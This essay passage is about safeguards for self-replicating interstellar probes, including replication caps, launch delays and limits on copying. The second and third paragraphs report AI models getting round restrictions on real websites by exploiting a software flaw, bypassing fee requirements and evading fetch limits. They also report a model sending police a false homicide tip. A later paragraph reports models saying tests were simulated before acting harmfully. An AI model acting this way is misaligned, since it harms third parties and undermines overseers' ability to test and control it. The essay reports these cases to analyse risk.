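*To evolve or not to evolve*, a study of self-replicating machines for use on the Moon, proposes several safeguards. Error-correcting codes would protect the copied instructions, and fixed neural weights would stop the machines from learning during operation. The machines would also be unable to send messages to one another, and control over scarce materials such as tungsten and cobalt would act as a kill switch. These restrictions suit construction robots better than probes that must deal with aliens. A probe that could not learn might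 struggle with an alien language, and without messages, probes could not warn one another about a mistake.

Current AI systems provide some evidence on whether a machine will stop at a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of them, the company's Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide.

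The incidents involved ordinary computer tasks, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal, but the same kind of failure would matter near an inhabited planet. A probe told to study microbes and forbidden to land might collect samples in a way that defeated the purpose of the ban. On Earth, the company could investigate, notify the agencies and restrict internet access during testing. A probe's makers could do nothing comparable until its report reached them.

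In September 2026, Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of an earlier incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at what the company called "concerning rates". Every time they took a harmful action, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

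Testing an Ambassador would raise the same problem, because its makers could rehearse alien contact only in simulation. If the AI recognised the simulation, its behaviour there, good or bad, might not carry over to a real encounter. Its makers would then have little basis for estimating *b* before launch.

### Launching later or limiting copies

If people cannot build a trustworthy local decision-maker, they could delay the launch. Forethought suggests waiting until people have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's design and rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits and the dangers are clearer.

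On Ord's figures, a sender that wants to reach as many galaxies as possible would lose very little by waiting a century. The wait might not even delay the first arrival at a nearby star if later, faster probes overtook earlier ones, as in Smith's models. It could do more harm to inhabitants whom an earlier probe would have saved from a disaster. A delay works only if every group able to launch agrees to it, since one that refused could send the least trustworthy probe first.

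The makers could instead delay only missions to places that might be inhabited. Michaud asks whether people should send a probe to a system where astronomers have already seen signs of intelligence. Avoiding such systems would protect societies that telescopes can detect, but not those without radio or industry.

Michaud's ban on self-replication would keep the number of probes under human control, but people would have to build every probe themselves. Sending one to each star within 100 light-years of Earth would take about 17,000 probes. At one launch a day, sending one to each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars would take nearly 700 million years.

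A ban would also be hard to define. One reader of Michaud's essay argues that any machine clever enough to build other machines can reproduce itself. Another points out that a human colony is a kind of self-reproducing machine, since it can send out more colonies that might become aggressive.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes limiting replication instead of banning it. The idea comes from human cells, which normally divide only 40 to 60 times because the protective ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a machine version, in which a tail of blank memory cells sits next to the building instructions. Each time the machine copies its memory, it skips the first cell, so the copy's tail is one cell shorter. When the tail runs out, further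 copying starts to remove the instructions themselves.

The length of the tail therefore sets the number of generations. If each machine made two copies, 14 generations would produce about 33,000 machines in total, enough to visit every star within 100 light-years. But if each made ten copies, 14 generations would produce more than 100 trillion. The makers would also need to limit how many copies each machine could make, and to prevent an intelligent machine from adding blank cells or designing a new machine without a tail.

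Ellery told Universe Today that he was not convinced runaway replication was realistic and that he wanted to show engineers were working on the problem. His limit would mean fewer probes and fewer copying errors, but the last generation of probes would still have to decide what to do about any aliens it found.
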